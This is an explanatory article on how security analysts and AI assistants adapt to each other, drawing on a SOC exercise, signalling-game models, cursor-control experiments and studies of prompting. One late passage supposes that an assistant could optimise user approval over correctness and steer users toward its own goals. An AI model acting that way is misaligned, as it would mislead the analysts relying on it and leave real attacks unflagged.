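# How human operators and AI assistants adapt to each other: phrasing requests, communication and autonomy

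## What co-adaptation means and where it has been observed

In co-adaptation, a person and an AI assistant each change their behaviour in response to changes in the other. The person, called the operator, uses or supervises the assistant in live work and is responsible for the result. Operators may learn to word their requests differently, or stop checking some kinds of answer. The assistant may change because it stores their corrections, because someone rewrites its instructions, or because its owners let it do more without asking.

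Much of the practical interest comes from the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Its monitoring software raises an alert when an event matches a detection rule or departs from the usual pattern. Most alerts have harmless causes, such as a mistyped password. Analysts, the operators who interpret this evidence, spend much of their time on triage, which means deciding whether an alert is harmless or needs further action. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a fourteen-month field study of a university SOC, describes analysts reading the alert, gathering evidence from logs and security tools, deciding whether to escalate, and recording the result in a ticket. The volume of alerts makes this difficult. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues,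 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them.

### The CyberAlly exercise

Mohsin and colleagues used an assistant called CyberAlly in mock attacks on a port. The port was a cyber range, a closed replica of real networks where an attack can do no outside damage. Four attackers faced ten defenders and tried to falsify the depth readings that guide ships along a 20-kilometre channel, seize control of the conveyor belt that loads iron ore, and disrupt the driverless trains that bring cargo to the quay.

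CyberAlly runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, which lets it answer questions in ordinary language. Developers steer the model partly through a system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the operator's messages. A language model becomes an agent when it can also take actions through tools. CyberAlly could search logs and cut a computer off from the network.

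In *CyberAlly* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a filter first discards duplicate alerts and those that resemble past harmless ones. One two-day event produced more than 60,000 alert messages, of which about 2,500 remained after background noise was removed and 210 after duplicates were removed. Suspicious alerts go to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed, together with records of earlier attacks and the current one. The assistant then posts a message in the defenders' chat channel that summarises the alert, recommends actions (sometimes down to the exact command) and gives its reasons.

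Mohsin and colleagues report that analysts at first struggled with the questions and answers of CyberAlly, an AI assistant, and then adapted "by refining their language and strategies". Over the same period, CyberAlly's autonomy rose on a scale from 0 (fully manual work) to 4 (almost no supervision). It went from level 1, where analysts verified everything it suggested, to level 2 for phishing emails and routine alerts. For low-risk tasks it reached a conditional level 3, acting by itself while analysts watched. The share of alerts that were false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigations went from three hours to one, and the average response time dropped from eight hours to 90 minutes.

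Those gains are large, but their cause is unclear. Mohsin and colleagues describe no comparison group, such as a second team defending the same port without the assistant, and they do not explain how they got the starting figures. Any defenders who came back for a later exercise would have known the range better, and the assistant had two years of exercise data to draw on. The filter alone could account for much of the fall in false positives, since it runs before an analyst types anything.

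The evidence on language is even thinner. Mohsin and colleagues write that communication "evolved" as autonomy increased, but they then describe the sequence of autonomy levels. They do not compare early requests with later ones, or count how often analysts had to reword a question or the assistant asked for clarification. Even the sequence of levels is uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper they describe CyberAlly as working at level 2, with approval for major actions.

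The data for a better account may exist. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2026) report in *DEFENGRAPH* that a five-day exercise on the port range produced more than 2,000 lines of team chat and 326 tickets, all on one shared timeline. They used the data to build and test a later assistant. Nobody seems to have studied how the wording in the chat changed.

### A two-part test

Changes in people and software count as co-adaptation only when each side changes in response to the other.

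CyberAlly meets the first condition if "the assistant" means everything that determines its behaviour in live work: the model, the system prompt, the stored records and the permissions. Analysts changed their wording, while the assistant gained permissions and had the analysts' tickets and feedback added to its knowledge base. CyberAlly only partly meets the second condition. Analysts reworded their requests because the answers were poor, and the assistant gained more freedom because analysts had come to trust it, so each side responded to the other. But no evidence connects the new wording to any change in the assistant's own messages, so co-adaptation is plausible in autonomy but undocumented in language.

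Co-adaptation requires a change that carries over into later behaviour. Each message in a conversation depends on the one before, so the term would mean little if it covered every exchange. *Socioduality* (2026), a framework for describing human-AI interaction, distinguishes lasting change from the ordinary influence of one message on the next. When a user verifies an answer, rejects it or rewords the question, the assistant's response has shaped the user's next move, but neither side has necessarily learned anything durable. A lasting change does not have to be an improvement. *Socioduality* allows that reciprocal updating may end in alignment, divergence, stagnation or escalation.

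The test is easiest to apply to an analyst who learns a fixed search tool. Over a few weeks, the analyst discovers which field names and filters the tool accepts and becomes much faster, but the tool itself does not change. This is therefore ordinary skill, not co-adaptation.

Suppose a film service revises its suggestions after every viewing, and the viewer watches whatever comes up. Only the service adapts, so this is not co-adaptation. But viewers rarely stay so passive, since what people see affects what they come to like. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) lists this drift in preferences, caused by the loop itself, among the things an adaptive system must treat as uncertain. Once the viewer's taste shifts with the suggestions and the suggestions follow the taste, the case counts as co-adaptation, even if the viewer never intended to adapt.

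Vendor updates are harder to classify. When a company releases a new version of its model to all customers, the analysts in one SOC may find that their old phrasing no longer works well and revise it. The analysts responded to the vendor, but the vendor did not respond to them, so this pair has not co-adapted. The customers as a whole may have co-adapted with the vendor if it trained the new version on their corrections. Reviewers disagree about whether to count that. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, excluded work on AI and society at large, while Moghaddam and Alipour included a theory of population-wide "coevolution" among their mutual cases. Studying the individual pair is more useful for anyone who wants to know whether a particular team has become more reliable.

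Some assistants keep no memory between sessions. Within a session, the model's input includes the earlier messages, so the assistant can follow a correction it received an hour before. A new session starts without that correction, so over weeks only the human operator adapts, unless someone adds the correction to the system prompt or the surrounding software keeps a record of it.

Wang and colleagues tested an assistant that kept such a record, a running log of alerts, tickets and system events across three exercises. Using GPT-4o and this log, the assistant recovered 72% of the defensive actions that human defenders had written in their tickets. When the researchers cleared the log before each exercise, leaving only the older background knowledge, it recovered 37%. The share of its suggestions that matched the tickets also fell, from 29% to 15%. This was an offline test on 24 held-out cases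 and no analyst talked to the system, so it provides no evidence about phrasing. It does show that much of what an operator experiences as the assistant's competence can depend on records stored outside the model, which a routine reset would delete.

### Personalisation, training and co-learning

Personalisation is the assistant's half of co-adaptation. One example from Moghaddam and Alipour is a system by Gao and colleagues (2024) that infers a user's preferences from the edits the user makes to its drafts. The user does nothing new. This would become co-adaptation if the user began to leave out instructions because the system could now guess them, and the system went on learning from the shorter requests.

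Training is planned teaching of a person or a model towards a goal set beforehand. CyberAlly received plenty of it. Mohsin and colleagues report that the underlying model made inaccurate assumptions about security events until developers retrained it on exercise logs and security playbooks. This retraining fitted the assistant to the port, which is different from adjusting to analysts whose habits were changing as they used it.

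Co-learning is harder to distinguish from co-adaptation because, as Kumar and colleagues found, researchers often use the two words for the same thing. They take their definition from van Zoelen, who studied people working with robots. In that definition, co-learning alternates between two stages. In the co-adaptation stage, the partners adapt their behaviour to the task and to each other. In the other, they communicate so that the behaviour that worked will last. A team could therefore co-adapt without co-learning if it found a good routine by chance and lost it by the following week.

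The opposite can happen as well, since learning concerns what each side knows and adaptation concerns what it does. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, make the knowledge explicit. In their model a planner's expertise H grows at the rate

dH/dt = α₁F_HA − β₁C

where F_HA is the feedback the planner receives from the AI, C is the planner's mental workload, and α₁ and β₁ are weights. The AI's competence A follows a matching equation,

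dA/dt = α₂F_AH − β₂σ

in which F_AH is the feedback from the planner and σ is the volatility of the environment, which makes old knowledge go stale. Each side learns from the other, but neither equation mentions how anybody acts. Changes in behaviour enter elsewhere in the model, for instance in a separate equation for how much authority the AI holds. Maathuis and Cools ran it as a simulation without human participants, so it clarifies the concept and is no evidence that teams behave this way. They also point to an earlier search-and-rescue experiment in which structured co-learning improved people's understanding of their robot partner without necessarily improving the team's performance.

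Some definitions of co-adaptation assume that it succeeds. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) defines it as the process through which a person and an AI build shared mental models, meaning overlapping pictures of the task, the equipment, each other's skills and who does what. Shared models may well be the hoped-for result, but including them in the definition rules out harmful co-adaptation. Tong also traces a long dispute over whether computers should be colleagues, as J.C.R. Licklider proposed in 1960, or instruments that extend human ability, as Douglas Engelbart argued in 1962. The two-part test applies whichever view is right. A plain tool can pass if its maintainers keep revising it as its users' habits change, while a conversational "teammate" that never changes will fail.

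### How often researchers have found it

The two reviews that counted cases of two-way adaptation report almost opposite results. Kumar and colleagues searched the literature published before January 2024 and classed 69 of 82 papers as describing it. Moghaddam and Alipour, in September 2026, found it in 7 of 50 works. Of the other 43, neither the human nor the AI adapts in 23, only the human adapts in 12, and only the AI adapts in 8.

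Most of the gap comes from how the reviewers chose their papers. Kumar and colleagues included only papers that involved two-way learning or adaptation, so a high share was almost guaranteed. Moghaddam and Alipour included anything that could contribute to an adaptive human-AI system, even benchmarks and sensing models in which no one would expect a person to change. They also aimed to cover the full range of mechanisms and did not search exhaustively. Seven in fifty is a fair sign of how rarely researchers set out to observe mutual adaptation, but it is not an estimate of how often it happens in workplaces.

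Kumar and colleagues collected mostly studies of people working with robots and other physical or simulated partners. In the earliest, from 2002, a person and an on-screen character tried to read each other's state of mind. In later studies, people carried a table with a robot or directed a simulated restaurant waiter that had to work out what their instructions meant. The waiter studies, which involved between 10 and 37 people, are the closest to phrasing requests. Samples were typically small, averaging about 20 participants, and 23 of the 77 papers that the review tabulates gave no participant numbers.

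The other weakness is that only 11 of the 50 works in Moghaddam and Alipour's review follow the interaction beyond a single episode. Researchers can see an operator reword a request in a single session, but they need longer studies to see whether the new wording lasts, or whether the assistant's later behaviour changes because of it and the operator then adjusts again.

Their seven mutual cases include the population-wide theory, a catalogue of interaction patterns between people and robots, a robot that asks for clarification as it and its user revise their beliefs, and an AI mediator whose draft statements change along with the group's opinions. The case closest to a SOC is reciprocal human-machine learning, in which experts and a classifier exchange feedback over repeated rounds. Mohsin and colleagues describe a security version by Cohen and colleagues (2025), in which two analysts and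 an AI system sorted messages from hacker forums. Detection became more accurate over time, and the analysts came to understand the threats better. Because both partners label every message in a sorting task, a researcher can see which partner changed its judgment and what preceded the change. Free-form chat between an analyst and an assistant like CyberAlly doesn't produce such a clear record.

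## A mathematical model of two sides learning a shared language

Search logs are tidier than team chat records. They hold the query, the results and the clicks, so a researcher can observe both sides of the exchange. *A Game-theoretic Approach to Data Interaction* (McCamish, Ghadakchi and colleagues, 2019) uses a search log to test a model of how a user and a database system arrive at a common language. The user has an intent but does not know how the database stores the answer, and the system has to infer the intent from the user's words alone. Both can change their habits after an exchange, which the CyberAlly exercise did not document.

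### The data interaction game

The model is a signalling game, in which one player knows something and sends a signal about it, and a second player acts on the signal. As *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) explains, the signals start with arbitrary meanings, and the players learn to coordinate from rewards over many rounds. In the version by McCamish and colleagues, the user types a query and the system picks an interpretation of it and returns the matching data. The user's reaction, such as a click, shows how good the answer was. Both players receive the same payoff, which on average is

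u(U,D) = Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ Uᵢⱼ Σₗ Dⱼₗ r(eᵢ,eₗ)

where

- eᵢ is one of the user's m possible intents, and πᵢ is the probability that it comes up;
- Uᵢⱼ is the probability that a user with intent eᵢ types qⱼ, one of n possible queries, and the whole table U is the user's strategy;
- Dⱼₗ is the probability that the system interprets query qⱼ as eₗ, and the whole table D is the system's strategy;
- r(eᵢ,eₗ) is the reward when the user wanted eᵢ and the system returned eₗ, in the simplest case 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

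Each row of U and D sums to 1. The payoff is the sum of each route's probability times its reward, where a route runs from an intent through a query to an answer.

McCamish and colleagues illustrate this with American universities that share the abbreviation MSU. A user is equally likely to want the ranking of Mississippi State, Michigan State or Missouri State, and can type either "MSU MI" or "MSU". In a poor pair of strategies, the user always types "MSU" and the system always answers with Michigan State. In a better pair, the user types "MSU MI" for Michigan State and "MSU" for the other two, and the system answers "MSU" with Mississippi State half the time and Missouri State the other half.

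| The user wants | Chance of a right answer, poor pair | Chance of a right answer, better pair |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi State | 0 | 1/2 |
| Michigan State | 1 | 1 |
| Missouri State | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average payoff | 1/3 | 2/3 |

### Why a pair can stay stuck

The user in the poor pair can't raise the payoff above 1/3 by changing queries alone, because the system answers both queries with Michigan State. The system can't raise it alone either, because the user types "MSU" for all three universities and whichever one the system returns is right a third of the time. Since neither side gains by changing alone, the pair is a Nash equilibrium. McCamish and colleagues expect a user and a system in this position to remain there.

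The two sides can escape this state without lowering the payoff. If the user starts typing "MSU MI" for Michigan State, the payoff is still 1/3, but "MSU" now stands for only two universities. The system can then raise the payoff to 2/3 by returning those two. One side has to make a change that brings no immediate reward, but a little random variation in wording might be enough to produce it.

Some equilibria are harder to leave. McCamish and colleagues give another example, with three intents and two queries, in which the rewards are unequal and the pair earns a total of 4.1. A better arrangement would earn 5, but to reach it the user must first move one intent to the other query and lose 0.1, because the system gains nothing by reinterpreting that query until then. Any change by one side alone lowers the total, so a pair that follows its immediate rewards will stay at 4.1.

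With only two queries, the user and system in the MSU example can achieve an average payoff of at most 2/3. Each query can contribute at most 1/3, whatever the user does, because the system must divide a total probability of 1 among its possible answers. A third query, such as "MSU MO" for Missouri State, raises the limit to 1, which they reach when each university has its own query and the system interprets all three correctly. But the payoff can still stay at 1/3 if the user keeps typing "MSU" and the system keeps returning Michigan State for every query, because neither gains by changing alone.

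### Do people learn this way?

To describe how users change their queries, McCamish and colleagues adopt a rule named after Alvin Roth and Ido Erev, who studied how people learn in experimental games. It works as follows:

1. For each intent eᵢ and query qⱼ, keep a running total Sᵢⱼ of the rewards that the query has earned. Every total starts above zero.
2. When the intent comes up, choose each query with a probability equal to its share of the totals: Uᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ / Σₖ Sᵢₖ, where k runs over all the queries.
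3. Add the reward r to the total of the query just used, and leave the others alone.
4. Recalculate the shares.

If both queries for Michigan State start with a total of 1, the user picks each half the time. One success with "MSU MI" raises its total to 2 and its probability to 2/3, and a second success raises the probability to 3/4. A failure adds nothing to the total. Early successes affect the user's choices more than later ones, and habits become harder to change as the totals grow. When both totals have reached 50, for example, another success raises the probability only from 0.5 to 0.505.

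McCamish and colleagues compared the Roth–Erev rule with five others on a log of Yahoo searches from July 2010. Under "win-keep/lose-randomise", a user repeats a query that worked and otherwise picks another at random. The Bush–Mosteller rule moves the probability of repeating a successful query a fixed fraction of the way towards 1, and Cross's rule makes that fraction depend on the size of the reward. A fourth rule uses only the latest reward, and the fifth adds forgetting to Roth–Erev.

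The researchers took three samples from the log, spanning about 8, 43 and 101 hours, and treated all the users in a sample as a single user. The longest sample had 195,468 interactions. They kept only cases where a user had tried at least two queries for the same intent, fitted each rule to the first 90% of the records, and used it to predict the queries in the rest. They also fitted the rules separately to people who had each entered at least 200 queries over a month. The table gives the mean squared error, where lower is better.

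| Rule | 8 hours | 43 hours | 101 hours | Individuals, one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roth–Erev | 0.2522 | 0.1827 | 0.0666 | 0.0345 |
| Bush–Mosteller | 0.2434 | 0.1880 | 0.0672 | 0.0364 |
| Cross | 0.2472 | 0.1908 | 0.0686 | 0.0353 |
| Win-keep/lose-randomise | 0.2364 | 0.1876 | 0.0713 | 0.0431 |

Roth–Erev did worst over 8 hours and best over the longer periods. It also fit 31 of the 41 individuals best, against 8 for Bush–Mosteller and 2 for Cross. The latest-reward rule did far worse than the rest. Forgetting made no difference, because the best estimate of how much people forgot was close to zero.

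McCamish and colleagues conclude that users remember what worked and build on it, but the evidence for this is weak. Over 101 hours, Roth–Erev beat Bush–Mosteller by less than 1%. Users in that sample also averaged about two and a half interactions each, too few for most of them to have built up a long history. The researchers suggest that Yahoo's query suggestions may have passed successful wordings from one user to another. The monthly data on individuals avoid that problem, but every rule in the comparison describes a user who learns, and none describes a user with fixed habits. Roth–Erev adds up rewards for the queries people typed, so its predictions will stay close to how often they typed each one. It would therefore fit someone who never changed quite well.

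### What the system's learning rule guarantees

The system in the model learns in much the same way, but it keeps a separate set of totals for each query. When it receives the query "MSU", it picks an interpretation at random, with probability proportional to the rewards each has earned for that query, and adds the new reward to that interpretation's total. The choice is random because a system that always returned its top-ranked answer would get little feedback on the others, and might never learn that users wanted one of them.

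McCamish and colleagues proved that, for a user with a fixed strategy, the expected payoff after the next round is never below the current payoff if the system returns one answer and the feedback is either right or wrong. A single round can still lower the actual payoff. With graded rewards, the expected payoff after the next round can also be lower than the current payoff, but these expected drops add up to a finite amount and the payoff converges with probability 1.

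They extended the result to a system that returns several answers at once. In the better MSU pair, a user looking for Mississippi State or Missouri State would have a 3/4 chance of seeing the right university in two independent draws, so the overall chance of success would rise from 2/3 to 5/6.

The guarantee also covers a user who learns by the Roth–Erev rule, but under narrower conditions. Feedback must again mark answers as either right or wrong, and the system must not update when the user does. The model also assumes that intents arrive independently with fixed probabilities and that a click reliably marks a good answer. The convergence proof requires each query to keep receiving rewards at some minimum rate, which is hard to ensure once users can abandon a query.

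Convergence does not guarantee a good language. In the proof, the expected improvement for each query depends on how much the reward differs between the system's interpretations. In the poor MSU pair, all three interpretations of "MSU" are right equally often, so the expected improvement is zero. McCamish and colleagues leave open which equilibrium two learners will reach.

A simulation of a million interactions, in which users began with habits fitted to the Yahoo log, compared the new rule with UCB-1, a standard method that favours answers with a good record and gives a bonus to those it has rarely shown. UCB-1 assumes that users do not change. It settled early on what each query meant and improved slowly, while the new rule ranked the right answers higher and kept improving. The new rule may take longer to start improving because it begins with random answers and explores more. No live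 users took part, so the simulation shows only that the method works when people behave roughly as the model assumes.

### When both sides adjust at once

The proofs assume that the user and the system take turns adjusting. In practice both may adjust at the same time, and then even a stable outcome can be poor. *The Stability of Human/Machine Learning Dynamics* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden) points out that a single learner's stable end point is at least locally optimal, but that this guarantee disappears when each learner's results depend on what the other does. *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024) studies a practical case in which a person controls a device through biological signals while the software that decodes the signals also adapts.

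Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested simultaneous adjustment with a much simpler task. Participants moved a cursor to make a bar on the screen as short as possible. The height of the bar depended on the cursor position h and on a number m that the machine controlled and the participant could not see. The person's cost was

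c_H = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

and the machine's was

c_M = ½m² + h² − hm.

Their interests were therefore neither the same nor directly opposed.

In the first experiment, the machine repeatedly moved m in the direction that lowered its own cost, at one of seven speeds. At speed zero, m stayed at −0.2. The person's best reply to a fixed m is h = m/3 − 2/15, which here is also −0.2. This pair of positions is the Nash equilibrium. At the highest speed, the machine set m equal to h almost at once. Putting m = h into the person's cost gives 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2. This point is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the person leads and the machine follows. As the theory predicted, the 20 participants' typical positions moved from the first equilibrium to the second when the machine sped up.

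The difference arises because the machine's speed affects what a person can learn by trial and error. If the machine is slow, a small cursor movement shows the person the cost of moving before the machine responds. If it is fast, the same movement shows the cost after the machine has responded, so the person can account for the response without knowing it exists.

Two further experiments, with 20 new participants each, changed how the machine learned. In one, it estimated how the person reacted to it and used that estimate to choose its best policy. In the other, it made small changes to its policy, observed the effect on its own cost, and kept going in whichever direction lowered that cost. The costs in the table come from putting the predicted end points into the two formulas.

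| What the machine does | Predicted end point (h, m) | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds still | (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Follows the person immediately | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Estimates the person's reactions | (0.276, 0.373) | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Tests changes to its own policy | (0, 0) | 0.096 | 0 |

A faster machine cut the person's cost by 44% without raising its own. Better estimates of the person's reactions helped the person further and hurt the machine, although the participants' positions in that experiment did not shift by a statistically significant amount. The policy-testing machine steered people to the outcome best for itself, even though they responded sensibly to the bar throughout. They still did better than with a machine that never moved, but worse than with one that simply followed them.

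*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the speed experiment with two-dimensional movements and 30 people in each version. Faster adaptation again lowered the human cost. A separate group also saw a small map of the costs around the cursor. This moved people back towards the Nash equilibrium, and at a middling speed their costs went up. The map showed the costs as if the machine would stay where it was, so it pointed people towards positions that stopped being good once the machine reacted.

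These tasks are short and involve a cursor and no language, but they suggest that the timing of changes matters as well as their content when an analyst works with an assistant. If a correction takes effect immediately, the analyst can see what it did. If someone rewrites the system prompt a month later, the analyst has probably been treating the assistant as fixed and may not connect the change to the correction.

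### How far the model fits language model assistants

The MSU user has only two queries, while someone writing to a language model can always add another word. The limit of 2/3 then no longer applies, and the pair's success depends on whether the user knows which detail to add. The model has also already learned ordinary English, so it will usually interpret "Missouri State" correctly the first time. Poor equilibria seem more likely with local expressions such as "close it out", which could mean marking an alert harmless in one team and ending an investigation in another.

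The table D also treats each query separately, whereas what a language model learns about one wording affects how it responds to similar ones. The system McCamish and colleagues built for large databases partly captures this by storing rewards for sequences of up to three words, so feedback on one query also affects others that share those sequences. This speeds up learning, but it can also spread mistaken associations.

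In a conversation, users can correct misunderstandings. A user who types "MSU" and gets Michigan State can reply "no, the one in Missouri", and the next answer will probably be right. In the game, the round would already have ended with a payoff of 0. If correcting "MSU" always works in the end, though, the user has little reason to start with a clearer query, and the pair may keep using two messages where one would do. To model this, the payoff would need to include a penalty for each extra turn.

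The user may also misjudge what the assistant can do. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* models this problem with robots. People often start with an inaccurate picture of a robot's abilities and adapt only partly as they watch it, so the robot in the model can choose actions that reveal what it can do. The database game doesn't include this option, and its users learn about the system only from the answers to their own queries. A language model, however, can tell an analyst that it can search a particular log.

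The assumption of a shared payoff is harder to repair. An assistant adapts to whatever signal its developers use to train or adjust it, which may be the user's approval rather than the answer's correctness. For a university ranking, approval and correctness are nearly the same. In triage they can differ, because an analyst who accepts a wrong "harmless" may never learn of the attack. Under the Roth–Erev rule, that answer earns the same reward as a correct one and becomes more likely next time. The proofs would still hold, but the payoff that rises would be approval. An assistant could also steer its users, since the policy-testing machine moved people towards its own goals without needing to know theirs.

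An assistant with no memory between sessions keeps the same table D from week to week, so only the user learns anything lasting. The payoff the user can reach depends on what the assistant can already interpret. If it responds correctly to "MSU MO", the user only has to discover that wording. If it answers everything with Michigan State, practice cannot raise the payoff above 1/3. Habit can also slow the user's learning. Someone with a total of 100 on one wording and 1 on another will try the second about once in a hundred requests, and so will adapt slowly if a model update has just made the first wording worse.

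## How people learn to phrase requests

The user in the database game only had to learn which query to type for each intent. "Learning to prompt", the usual name for getting better at making requests of a language model, involves at least four skills:

- choosing words that the assistant will interpret as intended;
- supplying context that it cannot see, such as what normally runs on a particular server;
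- dividing the task into parts that the operator can check separately;
- judging whether to rephrase a request that failed, or to give up and do the work another way.

Someone can be good at one of these and poor at another, and a better model does not help equally with all four.

### One alert, three requests

Suppose a monitoring tool raised an alert after a payroll server ran an encoded PowerShell command at 02:14. PowerShell is a Windows tool for running typed commands and scripts. Encoding turns a command into characters that nobody can read at a glance. Attackers encode commands to hide what they do, but plenty of ordinary software encodes them too. An analyst pastes the command into a chat with an assistant that cannot search the company's systems, and adds one of these requests.

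| Version | Request |
|---|---|
| Vague | "Is this bad?" |
| Better | "Is this PowerShell command malicious? It ran at 02:14 on a payroll server." |
| Good | "Decode this PowerShell command and explain each part. Then list what fits our nightly backup and what doesn't. It ran at 02:14 on a payroll server, under the backup account. The backup normally starts at 01:00 and never connects to the internet." |

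The better version uses "malicious" because "bad" could also mean badly written or likely to crash the server. It also gives the time and the type of server, but these don't help much because the assistant doesn't know what usually runs there at that hour. The good version includes that information. If the decoded command downloads a file from the internet, the assistant can now point out that the backup never does this. Otherwise, it could only say that attackers and administrators both download files this way.

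The good version also separates the decoding from the comparison, so the analyst can check the decoded text with an ordinary decoding tool before relying on the comparison. A bare "yes, malicious" would leave the analyst nothing to check.

The fourth skill is judging, once the answer arrives, whether rewording the request would help. If the assistant has explained the wrong part of the command, a clearer request will probably fix it. But if the answer depends on whether someone moved the backup to 02:00 that week, rewording won't help, and the analyst should ask the people who run the backup.

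### Why people choose different words

In older software, a user who typed the wrong word usually got no result. *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) examined the words people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas of computing. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. A program that recognised only its designer's favourite word would therefore fail on more than 80% of first attempts.

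*Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) reports that Furnas and colleagues found accepting synonyms to be only a partial remedy. Even with 20 synonyms for a single command, the chance of a match was only about 80%. Synonyms also made words ambiguous. In an application with just 25 commands, two people who chose the same word meant the same command only 15% of the time. Full sentences vary even more than single words, and one group of linguists listed 7,000 ways to ask a database about programmers who work for department managers.

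Language models have largely solved the problem of synonyms, since they treat "delete the file" and "get rid of the file" alike. They can still misread a phrase that a team uses in two senses, such as "close it out".

In an early study of text editors, *Natural command names and initial learning*, typists who had never used a computer spent two hours learning simple editing systems. It made little difference whether the commands were words they would naturally use, but they had much less difficulty when operations that required different syntax also had different names. A SOC may likewise gain more from using separate terms for separate actions than from finding the most natural term for each.

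### Borrowing a partner's words

People solve the vocabulary problem in conversation by copying each other. In experiments that Brennan describes, pairs of people who could not see each other had to put matching picture cards in the same order. The cards included one dog at first, then several dogs, which forced people to use longer descriptions, and then one dog again. In the last stage "dog" would have been enough, but 46–52% of the time people reused exactly the same longer term, even after talking about other objects in between. They did this more often with the same partner than with a new one. Across separate conversations, people chose the same term for the same object only about 10% of the time.

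Brennan and colleagues then tested whether people would do the same with a computer. Students queried a small database through a simulated text or speech system that sometimes replaced the user's word with its own. If a student asked which college Aida attended, the system might answer with the name of Aida's "school". In another condition, it first asked whether "college" meant "school". The table shows how often students used the system's word the next time they could.

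| What the system did | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about the user's word first | 94% | 88% |
| Answered, using its own word | 37% | 58% |

The second row is more surprising, because the system had understood the question, so the student had no need to change anything. The effect also lasted beyond the next message. Averaged over both conditions, students who returned to the item only after asking about others still used the system's word 59% of the time, compared with 72% (text) and 87% (speech) when they returned to it immediately.

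*Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010) discusses three explanations for why people reuse a partner's words. Reading a word makes it easier to produce, whoever wrote it. People may also reuse a partner's word because they can be sure the partner knows it, or because it seems polite or friendly.

*The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011), by the same group, reports five experiments in which participants took turns with a partner naming pictures and choosing pictures that matched the partner's descriptions. The researchers told some participants that the partner was a person and others that it was a computer, although a script produced every reply. Participants repeated the "computer's" words more than the "person's", and they repeated them most when they believed the computer was not very capable.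 Ease of recall cannot explain this difference, so people must borrow words partly to make sure they are understood. If so, they should borrow less as they come to think of assistants as capable.

Recent data are consistent with that, although they don't test it. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) examines real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and finds that users adopted the model's wording at about the rate people adopt each other's. The model adopted the users' wording more than they adopted the model's. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) describes a related test in which models wrote the next turn in existing conversations between people. Models trained only to continue text often copied the other speaker's style more than a person would, while models also trained to follow instructions were closer to the human level.

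This copying could stop analysts from learning better terms, because an assistant that repeats an analyst's "close it out" doesn't offer a clearer phrase. Copying may also make the two seem to agree when they don't. In a 2010 review, Branigan and colleagues cite children who both said "square" during a game but meant different things by it.

### What novices struggled with in 2023

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues watched ten people who were not AI experts try to improve a chatbot by rewriting its instructions. Participants tried ideas as they occurred to them and rarely tested one systematically. Many drew broad conclusions from a single success or failure. They also instructed the model as they would a person and were reluctant to include examples of the output they wanted, although examples often worked well with models of that time.

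Most of these are failures of judgement, the fourth skill. For example, someone who abandons a good instruction after one bad reply has wrongly blamed the instruction, and a clearer vocabulary would not have prevented that.

Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, tried to use the software itself to teach people how to phrase requests. Their system turned a request about a spreadsheet into computer code, ran the code and translated it back into plain English. A user who asked for "the long trips" might see the restatement "select the rows where duration is more than 10, then count them". In a study with 24 people, the researchers compared these restatements with general guidance on how to frame a query. Users who saw the restatements better understood what the system could do and what kind of language it needed.

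The method uses people's habit of borrowing words. Brennan recommended in 1996 that a system use only terms it also accepts as input, so that whatever users copy will work. A restatement derived from the code meets that condition. It also shows users misunderstandings they might not notice from the result alone, such as when the system interprets "long" in "long trip" as referring to distance.

### What analysts typed at work

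Records from a security operations centre (SOC) suggest fewer difficulties. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, over ten months ending in March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks, and had volunteered to try the model. GPT-4 could not reach the internet or the company's systems, so analysts had to enter any context themselves. Company policy forbade them to submit confidential data, so even skilled analysts could not provide some useful context.

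The average query was 25 words long, though a few queries containing long scripts raised that figure. The average answer was 161 words. About one query in ten was "what does [x] do", usually with a command pasted in. Other common forms were "what is [x]", "explain this" and "make this better". Even so, the researchers recorded 1,354 phrasing patterns before they merged similar ones. About 31% of queries concerned commands, 22% asked for help with writing, and 11% were about code.

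Analysts rarely stayed long on one topic. About 41% of queries stood alone, and the rest formed 532 conversations. Three quarters of these had only two or three queries, and only 11 had more than ten. In a typical editing conversation, the analyst wrote "Make this better", then "Make it shorter", then "Make it sound better". These analysts were correcting the output instead of specifying everything at the start. This is sensible for a paragraph, because the writer can see whether it has improved, but it works less well for an unfamiliar command, because an analyst who needs an explanation may not recognise when it is wrong.

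Only about 4% of queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Among queries about commands, 3% did, and these came from just seven analysts. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts prefer to have evidence and make the decision themselves. They may be right, but GPT-4 also often lacked the information it needed for a verdict, because it had no access to the network and policy kept confidential details out of the chat. Analysts who realised this would have asked for explanations even if they would have welcomed a reliable verdict.

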